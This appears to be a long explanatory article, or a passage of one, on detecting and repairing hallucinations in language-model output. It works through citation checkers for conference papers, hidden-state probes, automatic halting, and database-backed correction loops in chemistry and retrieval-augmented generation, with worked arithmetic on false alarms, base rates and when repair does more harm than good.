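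Of the 1,119 test entries, bibtex-updater verified 498 and marked 384 as hallucinated. The other 237 went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet labeled 151 of them hallucinated and 2 valid, and left 84 undecided. The cascade also flags the undecided entries, and it reaches a sensitivity of 0.990 with a false-positive rate of 0.037. At a 2% base rate, about 35% of its flags would be correct. Sonnet tends to flag references that are missing from one database, but this does less harm in the cascade because few correct references reach Sonnet.

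Sonnet contributed almost nothing to this result. It cleared only 2 of the 237 uncertain entries, so a system that flagged all of them would have raised 621 flags instead of 619. The result depended on bibtex-updater verifying nearly every correct entry by itself. The test made that easy, because Kim and colleagues included a correct entry only if they could confirm it in databases. They had also developed bibtex-updater alongside the list of error types. For both reasons, they call the result an upper bound and leave the cascade out of their ranking. There is some evidence that bibtex-updater was not just reproducing the benchmark's labels. An audit found 52 real papers that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as hallucinated, and bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them.

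The cascade did worse on two other sets of references. On the second public test set, its false-positive rate was 0.058, which would give a precision of 26% at a 2% base rate. On biomedical references, its false-positive rate was 0.189 and its sensitivity was 0.975, which would give a precision under 10% at the same base rate. Sonnet was far more useful on the biomedical references. Bibtex-updater could not settle about 108 of the 152 correct ones, and Sonnet cleared roughly 96 of those.

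### When a missed fabrication costs more than a check

A checker with many false alarms can still be worth running. Kim and colleagues argue that high sensitivity matters most when missing a fabrication is far worse than checking a reference by hand, or when people will examine every flag anyway. They estimate that a conference the size of NeurIPS receives about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. The table is based on the assumptions that 2% of those 500,000 references are hallucinated and that a person needs five minutes to check a flag.

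| Checker | Hallucinations caught, of 10,000 | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,760 | 24,500 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9,060 | 75,460 | 7,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 9,900 | 211,190 | 18,400 |
| Cascade (upper bound) | 9,900 | 18,130 | 2,300 |

Replacing Gemini with Opus would catch 4,300 more hallucinations and produce about 55,000 more flags, or 13 extra checks for each extra catch. Those 13 checks would take roughly an hour, which an organiser could reasonably think worthwhile to keep an invented source out of the published record. Replacing Opus with Sonnet and its tool would require about 163 checks per extra catch, or nearly 14 hours. The number of checks per extra catch rises quickly if hallucinations are rarer than 2%. At 0.2%, replacing Gemini with Opus would require about 120.

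A detector can also have high sensitivity without raising the most false alarms. Kim and colleagues suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 for cases where a miss would be serious, but in their September run, Sonnet 4.6 without any tool caught slightly more hallucinations and raised less than a quarter as many false alarms.

The hours don't measure the harm to authors. A flag is an accusation against a named person, and ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. ICML asks area chairs to report a paper if they see at least two hallucinated references, or one together with other signs of careless AI use. That rule depends on a person having looked for each work. If a conference applied the two-reference threshold directly to the cascade's flags, and false alarms were independent, 56% of papers with 50 correct references would meet it. In practice, false alarms probably cluster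 in certain papers, so fewer authors would face an accusation, but each would have more flags to answer.

False alarms would affect some groups of authors much more than others. Averaged over eighteen checkers, the false-positive rate was 0.44 for correct references to ICML papers and 0.09 for correct references to papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. None of the ICML references in the public test sets had a DOI, while all of the CVPR references did. Authors who cite very recent work are also more likely to have correct references flagged.

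Kim and colleagues advise against using any of these tools to reject papers automatically or screen authors for misconduct. They recommend that each flag come with its evidence, so that an author can clear it by supplying a working identifier or a database record. Even a confirmed error is weak evidence of intent. After GPTZero published its list, one paper's authors replied that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and supplied the details of a real paper on a related subject.

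## Probes that watch an answer as it is written

A conference can spend minutes checking each reference because the paper is already finished. A chatbot's answer appears word by word, too fast for a program that searches the web for every claim. Some detectors therefore use the numbers the model computes while it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one that detects invented *entities*, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. They count an entity as hallucinated if a web search fails to support it.

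### How the probe works

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in one of these lists by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into an estimate of the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay.

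To find good weights, Obeso and colleagues collected about 25,000 answers from five models. Most were long answers to prompts that asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the entities and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated, and each token takes the label of its entity.

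An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because an average over all the tokens would dilute the signal when only some are wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong.

A *LoRA probe* also adds small trainable adapters to the model's layers, which improves detection but changes what the model writes. When Obeso and colleagues trained the adapters without limiting these changes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising departures from the original model's output brought the score back up to 71.2% and reduced the probe's AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

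### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. To score an entity, they cut the text just before it, had the model continue ten times from that point, and grouped the continuations that meant the same thing. If *p(c)* is the share of continuations in group *c*, then

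semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If all ten continuations give the same date, the entropy is zero. If they give ten different dates, it is log 10, or about 2.3, which suggests the model is guessing. The method misses errors the model makes consistently. It can also raise false alarms in long text, where a correct sentence can often continue in several ways.

On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA probe had an AUC of 0.90, the linear probe 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.71. With thresholds set so that each method flagged 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. The LoRA probe did about as well on medical questions, which were not in its training data. On short trivia questions it caught 95%, but Obeso and colleagues had kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five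 times.

Suppose 5% of the entities in ordinary use are wrong. Among 1,000 entities, the LoRA probe would flag 36 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones, for a precision of 28%. Semantic entropy would have a precision of 17%. Precision would be much higher on the test prompts, because they tend to produce more errors. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from the same collection with Gemma-3-12B, and about 35% of the entities in the model's answers were unsupported or impossible to verify. At that base rate, the LoRA probe's precision would be 79%.

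A probe with a higher AUC need not catch many more hallucinations at the same false-positive rate. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They report that AUC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. The AUC figures are doubtful, since the paper's results table gives identical values for AUC and accuracy. At a fixed threshold, the new probe's precision was 89% on long factual answers and 32% on medical ones.

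### False alarms over a whole answer

A long answer gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If false alarms are independent and each correct entity has a probability *f* of triggering one, the chance of at least one among *m* correct entities is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 40 correct entities and *f* = 10%, that chance is 98.5%, and the average answer has four false alarms. At a base rate of 5%, an answer of this length would also contain about two wrong entities, of which the probe would catch one or two. Readers could still find the flags useful as highlights, but a system that stopped at the first flag would cut off nearly every fully correct answer of this length.

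Holding the chance of a false alarm to 5% requires an *f* of about 0.13%, nearly 80 times lower. Obeso and colleagues report the share of hallucinations caught only at *f* = 10%. The lower two rows of the table give rough estimates for lower rates, assuming that the scores of correct and hallucinated entities follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.905, this assumption implies that the probe catches 72% of hallucinations at *f* = 10%, which matches the measurement.

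| False-positive rate | Hallucinations caught | Precision if 5% are wrong | Chance of a false alarm in 40 correct entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (measured) | 72% | 28% | 98.5% |
| 1% (estimated) | 32% | 63% | 33% |
| 0.13% (estimated) | 12% | 83% | 5% |

The estimate for 0.13% is the least reliable because it depends on the extreme tail of the curve, where real scores are most likely to differ from the assumed shape.

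As with citation checkers, false alarms probably cluster. An obscure topic, for example, could raise the scores of all the entities in an answer. Suppose *f* is 1% in half of all answers and 19% in the other half. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one false alarm among 40 correct entities falls from 98.5% to 67%. If the probe always flagged either all 40 or none, the chance would be 10%, and an *f* of 5% would meet the 5% target.

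Whatever the dependence is, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 40 × *f*, so an *f* of 0.125% keeps it at or below 5%. To justify a higher *f*, a designer would have to measure how many fully correct answers receive a flag.

The requirement is even stricter for a detector that can raise an alarm at any token. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested several such detectors on answers based on supplied documents, where a hallucination is text that the documents do not support. When allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, every detector caught fewer than a third of the points where a hallucination began. Answers had about 120 tokens, so if tokens were independent, about 70% of answers without hallucinations would contain a false alarm. Itkin calculates that reducing this to 1% would require about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens.

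The alarms also came late. The fastest detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations they caught, and hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens. A reader would often have seen the whole error before the alarm.

### Stopping in the middle of an answer

Obeso and colleagues tested automatic halting on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replied that it did not know. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. The table converts these percentages into counts.

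| Result per 1,000 questions | Without the probe | With halting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answer | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

Halting removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations currently requires losing about half the correct answers, which they consider impractical. For the other four models they tested, halting removed 46% to 71% of the correct answers.

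This system has *s* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.55 as a detector of wrong answers, so a halt multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by only 1.5. About 80% of the halted answers were wrong, compared with 72% of all attempted answers. The high *f* may reflect the difficulty of the questions, since a model's uncertainty can be high even when its answer is right.

The same threshold would achieve much less for a model that is usually right. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are correct and *s* and *f* stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would stop 41 of the 50 wrong ones and about 520 of the 950 correct ones. Accuracy on the remaining answers would rise from 95% to 98%, but users would lose more than half of all answers. The system would stop more than twelve correct answers for each error it prevented, whereas on SimpleQA it prevented about four errors for each correct answer it stopped.

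A decision to stop early is also based on less evidence. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the detector described in *DRIFT* (2026) had an AUC 4.9 percentage points higher on complete answers than on the first 5% of their tokens.

Another detector, in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), passes its alarm threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of an error and saves an average of 18 further tokens in hallucinated answers. But 28% of the tokens it flags are false alarms, and the 18-token average leaves out the correct answers it would interrupt. The paper says that anyone who uses the detector to stop answers must count those interruptions too.

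### Noisy labels and larger models

The measured values of *s* and *f* depend on Claude's labels, which contain errors. To estimate the error rate, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 false details in reworded Wikipedia passages. Their labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. In a separate check of 50 entities from ordinary answers, a person agreed with 84% of the labels.

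Errors in the labels can make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose that 20% of entities are wrong and the labelling system errs at the rates measured on Wikipedia. It would then label 29% of entities as hallucinated, but only 56% of those would actually be wrong, so a perfect probe would appear to miss 44% of hallucinations. Label errors can also make a probe look better than it is, because it may learn Claude's mistakes during training and then get credit for repeating them in the test. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with a stronger Claude model, AUC rose by only about 0.01, but two related models may share many mistakes.

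Longer answers can make the labels worse. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two people found 138 answers free of hallucinations, but an AI judge flagged 73 of them (52.9%). After another model cut the same answers down to their essential content, the judge flagged 23.2%.

A probe's operating point also depends on which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues ran each model's probe on the other models' answers. AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model, but all the probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model may state true facts that the smaller monitoring model does not know, which would raise *f*.

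Larger models also tend to make fewer mistakes, so precision would fall for two reasons. If the base rate fell from 5% to 2% while *f* rose from 10% to 15%, the LoRA probe's precision would drop from 28% to 9%. This problem particularly affects outside monitors, which can't access a commercial model's hidden states and have to run its text through a model of their own that may encode fewer facts. A larger monitoring model helps, since probes on larger models performed better in these tests.

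### Correcting the text and carrying on

A system can also try to repair an answer while the model writes it. *Token-Guard* (2026), for example, scores possible next tokens before accepting them and repairs passages that score badly. A more direct approach is to shift the hidden states away from the pattern that a probe associates with hallucination. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detection Without Correction*, using trivia questions and seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. They tested six adjustment strengths on each model, and none corrected a single wrong answer. They changed only one layer at one position, so broader adjustments might still work. But a probe can detect signs that an answer is wrong even when the model does not know the right one.

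Prasad and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire had more success by letting the model write its own corrections. Their system uses one probe to find entities in Gemma-3-12B's text and another to estimate the probability that each is hallucinated. If the probability is at least 0.7, the model decides whether to keep, correct or withdraw the entity, and inserts any correction into the answer before continuing.

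Two more probes grade the corrections and withdrawals. Prasad and colleagues used these grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In the best-performing version, the model drafts 32 responses to each flag and the system uses the grades to help choose among them.

The original model produced an average of 17.5 hallucinations per answer. Training alone reduced this to 15.8. When the system also inserted corrections into the text, the model made fewer errors afterwards, and the average fell to 9.6. Counting the errors that the corrections resolved, minus the damage they did, brings the average to 7.4, which is 58% below the original. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the same work, reports that inserting corrections reduced later errors by about 25% even in the original model. Much of the improvement therefore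 comes from having corrections in the text, even poor ones.

In the trained system, the probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were right. They raised about 0.9 false alarms per 59-entity answer, so *f* was about 1.8%. If false alarms were independent, about six in ten answers would contain at least one.

Each of these false alarms did damage, because the trained model never kept a correct entity that the probe had flagged. Before training, and with only one draft per flag, it had kept between 29% and 44% of them. The change is probably due to the reward scheme, which gave no reward for keeping an entity, even a correct one, and so did not train the model to recognize when a flag was wrong.

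A wrong correction can also spoil the text that follows. In one answer about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model incorrectly wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and withdrawing what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

On average, the model corrected or withdrew 3.1 hallucinations per answer and wrongly changed or withdrew 0.9 correct entities. This was a clear gain in answers where about 16% of the entities were wrong. If fewer than about 5% were wrong and the detection and repair rates stayed the same, the model would damage more entities than it repaired. The system could then improve answers only if the inserted corrections prevented enough later errors to make up the difference.

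## Chemistry answers checked against databases: when repair helps and when it harms

When a probe flagged an entity in Goodfire's system, the model had to correct it from memory. A repair loop can look up the right value instead. Chemistry suits this approach because public databases list many of the facts a model writes about, such as molecular formulas and the half-lives of isotopes.

One research team built such a loop and tested it on 528 questions about molecules and crystals, ranging from famous compounds to recently reported ones. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B answered the questions. A hallucination here is a value that is false according to reference data.

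Suppose a model describes the antibiotic ampicillin and gets one atom count wrong in its formula. A program uses fixed text patterns to extract the formula and link it to the name. It first tests whether the formula is well formed, then compares it with the entry in PubChem, a public database of molecules. For crystals, it uses the Materials Project, a database of calculated properties. If the values disagree, the system gives the model the reference value and has it answer again. It leaves unflagged answers alone, so it looked up a reference for only 17 of every 100 answers.

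The program can check only what it can extract. It extracted a formula from 80% of answers and missed some of the others because it was not designed to read typographic subscripts. It extracted a space group, the label for a crystal's symmetry, from only 54%.

### The break-even point

Whether a loop like this helps depends on the base rate π, the detector's operating point (*s*, *f*), and the rewriting step's *repair success*, *r*, and *break rate*, *b*. Repair success is the chance that rewriting corrects a flagged wrong claim, and the break rate is the chance that it makes a flagged correct claim wrong.

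A wrong claim becomes correct only if the detector flags it and the repair works, which has probability *s* × *r*. A share π(1 − s·r) of all claims therefore stays wrong. A correct claim becomes wrong only if the detector raises a false alarm and the rewrite breaks it, which adds (1 − π)·f·b. Together,

error rate after repair = π(1 − s·r) + (1 − π)·f·b

Repair lowers the error rate if it fixes more claims than it breaks, so πsr must exceed (1 − π)fb. Rearranged, the condition is

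π/(1 − π) > f·b/(s·r)

The same condition can be written for the flagged claims alone. A share of them equal to the precision is wrong, and the loop fixes a fraction *r* of those. The rest are correct, and it breaks a fraction *b*. Fixes outnumber breakages when

precision > b/(r + b)

For example, take *s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. If 220 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the detector flags 176 of them and the loop fixes about 158. It also flags 78 correct claims and breaks about 23. That leaves about 85 errors, down from 220. If only 20 claims are wrong, the loop fixes about 14 and breaks about 29, so errors rise from 20 to about 35.

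| Base rate | Fixed per 1,000 claims | Broken per 1,000 claims | Error rate after repair | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 158 | 23 | 8.5% | 69% |
| 10% | 72 | 27 | 5.5% | 47% |
| 4% | 29 | 29 | 4.0% | 25% |
| 2% | 14 | 29 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3.0% | 0% |

The loop adds as many errors as it removes at a base rate of 4%, where precision is 25%. At lower base rates, it adds more than it removes, and in a text with no errors it would make 3% of the claims wrong.

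The required precision of 25% is already low, and it falls further if rewriting rarely breaks correct claims. With *b* = 0.03 instead of 0.3, a precision of just over 3% is enough, and the loop breaks even at a base rate of 0.4%. Halving the break rate *b* helps exactly as much as halving the false-positive rate *f*, because the two appear only as a product. If rewriting breaks correct claims as often as it fixes wrong ones, most of the flags must be right.

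Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) derives the same accounting for any extra model call, using the rate at which wrong answers are corrected (here *s·r*) and the rate at which correct answers are corrupted (*f·b*). To raise accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate if 75% of answers start out correct, and more than 19 times if 95% do. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also notes that a small rate of harm can cancel a much larger rate of recovery when most answers start out correct.

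In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. Solutions from Llama 3.2 raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%, but Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, because Llama corrected 32 wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones.

Llama and Mistral differed in their base rates, and Llama also spoiled a larger share of its correct answers (27%, against Mistral's 6%). This break rate depends on the whole set-up and can change with the model's input. In a programming test, a model revising 357 working programs broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it was also given material written by another model.

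### What the chemistry loop repaired

Repair reduced the share of wrong formulas in the models' answers from 22% to about 4%. The loop caught 82% of the wrong formulas and fixed 97% of those it caught. With these values, and assuming the loop broke no correct formulas, the identity gives an error rate of 4.5%, close to the measured rate. Across the kinds of claim tested, repair succeeded 80% to 97% of the time when the loop supplied a reference value.

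The table compares three kinds of claim. A compound's *formation energy* is the energy absorbed or released when it forms from its elements. The precision figures come from a separate run of the checker on the original answers.

| Claim | Wrong before repair | Precision of flags | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 51% | 86 | 6 |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 55% | 45 | 18 |
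| Space group | 5.8% | 20% | 5 | 7 |

Nearly half of the flags on formulas were false alarms, yet the loop fixed 14 formulas for each one it broke. In the separate run, the checker caught 92% of wrong formulas. Combined with its 51% precision, this implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the correct ones, which would be roughly 85 false alarms in this comparison. If six of those ended in a wrong formula, *b* was about 7%, and the loop would have broken even at a precision of 7%. The break rate was probably so low because the reference value was usually the one the model had already given.

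Space groups had the lowest base rate and the least precise flags, and the loop broke two more space-group answers than it fixed, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the changes in all three rows are also chance, because the team compared separate runs of the models, and a model can give a different answer on a second run without any repair.

The loop helped most where errors were most common. Of the 248 errors the team confirmed, Qwen3-235B made 131 and GPT-5.5 made 18. Most of the wrong formulas were for rare compounds. The pattern was the same when the team adapted the loop to the half-lives of 63 isotopes, where overall accuracy rose from 81% to 91%. Accuracy rose from 44% to 76% for superheavy and exotic isotopes, but only from 98% to 99% for famous ones.

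Base rates in chemistry also depend on training. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) checked claims about molecular structure in models' written reasoning. Even the most faithful released model invented about 14% of these claims. The researchers also trained a model with such checks as part of the reward, and it invented 4.3%. At the example's operating point and repair rates, a repair loop would cut the first model's errors from 14% to 6.5%, but the second model's only from 4.3% to 4.1%. If the second model improved further, the loop would add more errors than it removed.

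The loop also did better than giving the models the reference facts with every question. In a conversational version of that approach, only 0.3% of the formulas the models gave were wrong, but in 42% of cases they gave no formula that the program could grade. If those cases count as failures, the loop produced more correct answers, with about a third as many lookups.

### Flags with and without a reference value

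When a database check finds an error, it also supplies the replacement value. Most other detectors only mark a claim as suspect, so the model must find the right value itself, which lowers *r*.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the content of feedback matters. Models had up to ten attempts at each problem and received feedback after every wrong answer. In one condition, they were told only that the answer was wrong. In another, a second model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition, which was 26.7 percentage points higher than without them. All the models still scored lower than they would have if they had used all of the feedback. The experiment measures repair success but not the break rate, because the models never received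 feedback on correct answers.

The chemistry team compared its database check with detectors that supply no reference value. One detector had the model answer eight times and flagged a value if the most common answer appeared in at most two of them. The team also tested semantic entropy, which the previous section described, and an AI judge without tools.

| Detector | Formulas: sensitivity | Formulas: precision | Formation energies: sensitivity | Formation energies: precision |
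|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 92% | 51% | 31% | 55% |
| AI judge | 71% | 86% | 53% | 53% |
| Agreement of eight answers | 85% | 40% | 67% | 36% |
| Semantic entropy | 93% | 31% | 57% | 51% |

On formation energies, the agreement test caught more than twice as many errors as the database check, so the team added it as a second stage to examine only the claims that the database check had passed. Sensitivity rose to about 94%, but only 28% of the claims flagged by the second stage were wrong. The team has not yet tested whether this stage makes answers more accurate, because it provides no reference value to give the model. Asking the models to critique their own answers without a database did not help.

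At 28% precision, a detector raises about 2.6 false alarms for every real error it flags. The share of flagged correct claims that the model breaks (*b*) must therefore stay below about 0.39 times the share of flagged errors that it fixes (*r*). A model that can fix 97% of flagged errors because it is given the right value can break up to 38% of flagged correct claims before the loop adds more errors than it removes. If it has no reference and can fix only 30%, the limit is 12%.

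The agreement test would be more useful if its flags triggered a database lookup, a combination the team suggests but has not tested. The gain would be limited to claims the database covers, but a second detector is most valuable for claims that can't be matched to an entry.

### When the reference causes the false alarm

The loop slightly harmed Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 when the team applied it to 35 physical constants, such as the electron's charge. Both models had every constant right before repair. Afterwards, Claude had one wrong (97.1% right) and GPT-5.5 had two wrong (94.3% right). The two open-weight models each got about two more constants right. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the team traced every loss by Claude and GPT-5.5 to a false alarm on a correct value.

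The cause was an outdated convention for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which describes the entropy of an idealised gas at 1 kelvin. Entropy depends on pressure, so the constant's value depends on which standard pressure is used. The entry *Sackur–Tetrode constant* in the IUPAC Gold Book, a standard dictionary of chemical terms, gives −1.1517 at 100 kilopascals. At one atmosphere, the older standard, the value is about −1.1649. Both values are correct, but a checker that stores only one will reject the other.

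After the team corrected the reference and reran the test, the number of individual runs in which repair harmed an answer by Claude or GPT-5.5 fell from five to zero. The team had also added a confidence threshold to stop doubtful repairs, but it stopped none. The confidence score was the share of an answer's claims that passed the check, so for an answer with one claim it added no information beyond the flag.

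Conventions caused far more false alarms on band gaps. A material's *band gap* is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The checker flagged 116 band gaps, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The reference values were calculated, and calculated band gaps differ a great deal from experimental ones. According to the documentation page *Electronic Structure*, Materials Project's calculated band gaps are typically about 40% too low, and its calculations wrongly class several known insulators as metals. Materials Project also changed how it extracts and stores band gaps in late 2024, so a model's answer that repeats an older entry may not match the current one.

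The team then accepted either the calculated or the experimental value as correct, and the measured error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero. Without that change, at most 9 of the 116 flags could have marked real errors, a precision of at most 8%.

These false alarms are more dangerous than the ones on formulas. If the checker misreads a correct formula, the model is sent the same formula it gave, so it has nothing to change. If the reference is wrong or follows another convention, the loop prompts the model to replace a good value with a bad one, and models often do.

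Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often models adopt wrong values from search results. They replaced the right value in the results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On questions that the models had answered correctly without searching, 14 models adopted the false value 56% of the time on average. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did so 33% to 40% of the time on a smaller set of questions. Implausible values misled the models less often, but a band gap calculated by another method is plausible. If repair changed one third of the correct values, repairing the 116 flagged band gaps would have fixed at most 9 and replaced about 36 experimental values with calculated ones.

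When Yang and colleagues told the agents to verify what their tools returned, the agents adopted fewer false values and remained nearly as accurate when the tools were right. In a repair loop, a similar instruction should lower *b* without reducing *r* much.

A loop that always defers to its database treats the database as right whenever it disagrees with the model. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show that no fixed rule of this kind can be best everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often the supplied information is correct. They asked models the same questions with correct and incorrect facts attached. When the attached facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8% of the questions it could answer unaided, although it was free to use its own knowledge. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 12%, though that model declined to answer more often than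 it answered wrongly.

Real databases contain errors. In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026), an AI model compared 500 records with the papers they came from and found 93.4% correct. Suppose a correction loop uses a reference of that quality, and that the errors in the reference and in the model's answers are independent. If the model is wrong about 22% of 1,000 values, the database will be right in about 205 disagreements and the model in about 51. If the model is wrong about only 2%, the database will be right in about 19 and the model in about 65, so most corrections would replace a right answer with a wrong one. PubChem is probably more reliable than a database compiled by a language model, so the model's error rate would have to be lower before correcting against PubChem did more harm than good.

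This reversal has already happened in some tests of frontier models. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research problems in theoretical physics, graders at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The experts who had supplied the reference solutions then found subtle mistakes in their own work, and Astra was right in every such case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates real model errors from defective reference solutions and from grading errors. The grading errors arise mainly when a rule-based grader rejects a correct answer written in an equivalent form or a different convention.

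In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in precision. They had models translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used AI judges to reject translations that changed the meaning. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, human reviewers confirmed 54 of 67 rejections, or 81%. One of the same judges then graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Other AI models reviewed its 54 rejections and confirmed only 4, or 7%. The example loop needs a precision of 25%, so it would improve the older agent's translations and damage the newer models'.

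A fault in the checker can also make a repair loop look more effective than it is. In the first test on physical constants, measured accuracy rose from 84% to 99%, but about 23 of the 29 original "errors" were correct values in scientific notation whose exponents the checker had dropped. Repair had prompted the models to rewrite the same numbers in a format the checker could read. After the team fixed the checker, accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.7%.

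### Repairing claims that the answer does not depend on

More accurate claims do not always lead to more accurate answers. The team gave the models 52 tasks whose final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a compound's molar mass (the mass of a fixed number of its molecules) from its formula. Accuracy was 83% without repair and 80% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

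The loop raised flags in 58% of cases, mostly on incidental claims that the models included because their instructions encouraged them to state checkable facts. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned claims with no bearing on the final answer. Rewriting an answer to fix such a claim can't correct the conclusion, but it gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Repair made 8% of the correct answers wrong.

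Of every 1,000 answers, about 90 were wrong because of an error in the underlying fact, and the loop fixed 28% of those, or about 25. It also made about 66 of the 830 correct answers wrong. These rates imply an accuracy of about 79% after the loop, close to the 80% the team measured. Many of the remaining errors were in the arithmetic, which the loop did not check.

The team then extended the check to the final answer. A program used the verified facts to calculate the molar mass, or whatever else the task required, and gave the model the result if the model's answer differed. This fixed 19 answers and broke 5, raising accuracy to 90%. Qwen3-235B accounted for the entire net gain, rising from 73% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each gained about two percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest accuracy before repair, fell from 96% to 92%.

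## Repairing answers drawn from retrieved documents

A chemistry database holds one value per entry, so a program can look up the right answer and insert it. Most questions can't be answered from such an entry, and many chatbots search a collection of documents instead. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The model may still contradict the passages or add details they don't contain. Researchers who study RAG usually count both as hallucinations, even if the added details are true.

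*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test set of this kind. It contains 17,790 answers from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions, summarised news articles, or described restaurants and bars from structured data and reviews (a task called data-to-text). Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each answer.

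The annotators found at least one hallucination in 43% of the answers. The rate was 69% for data-to-text and 29% for question answering. GPT-4's rate for question answering was only about 5% (48 of 989 answers).

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests a two-stage repair system on RAGTruth. A detector first selects answers that seem to contain a hallucination. A verifier then checks each claim in those answers, and the system deletes, replaces or rewrites the claims that fail.

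### Selecting answers

The detector is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on other RAGTruth answers. It gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict.

| Annotators' verdict | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 740 | 203 | 943 |
| Clean | 176 | 1,581 | 1,757 |
| All answers | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

The detector flagged 916 answers, and 80.8% of them contained an annotated hallucination. It caught 78.5% of the faulty answers and flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean ones, a false-alarm rate *f* of 10%. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of a hallucination by 7.8. Precision was this high partly because the base rate was 35%. With the same detector, precision would be 29% at a base rate of 5%, like GPT-4's on questions, and 14% at a base rate of 2%.

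This detector has an F1 of 79.6% on RAGTruth. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, 2026) reports an only slightly higher F1 of 81.8% for a detector released in July, so a newer detector would probably face the same problem.

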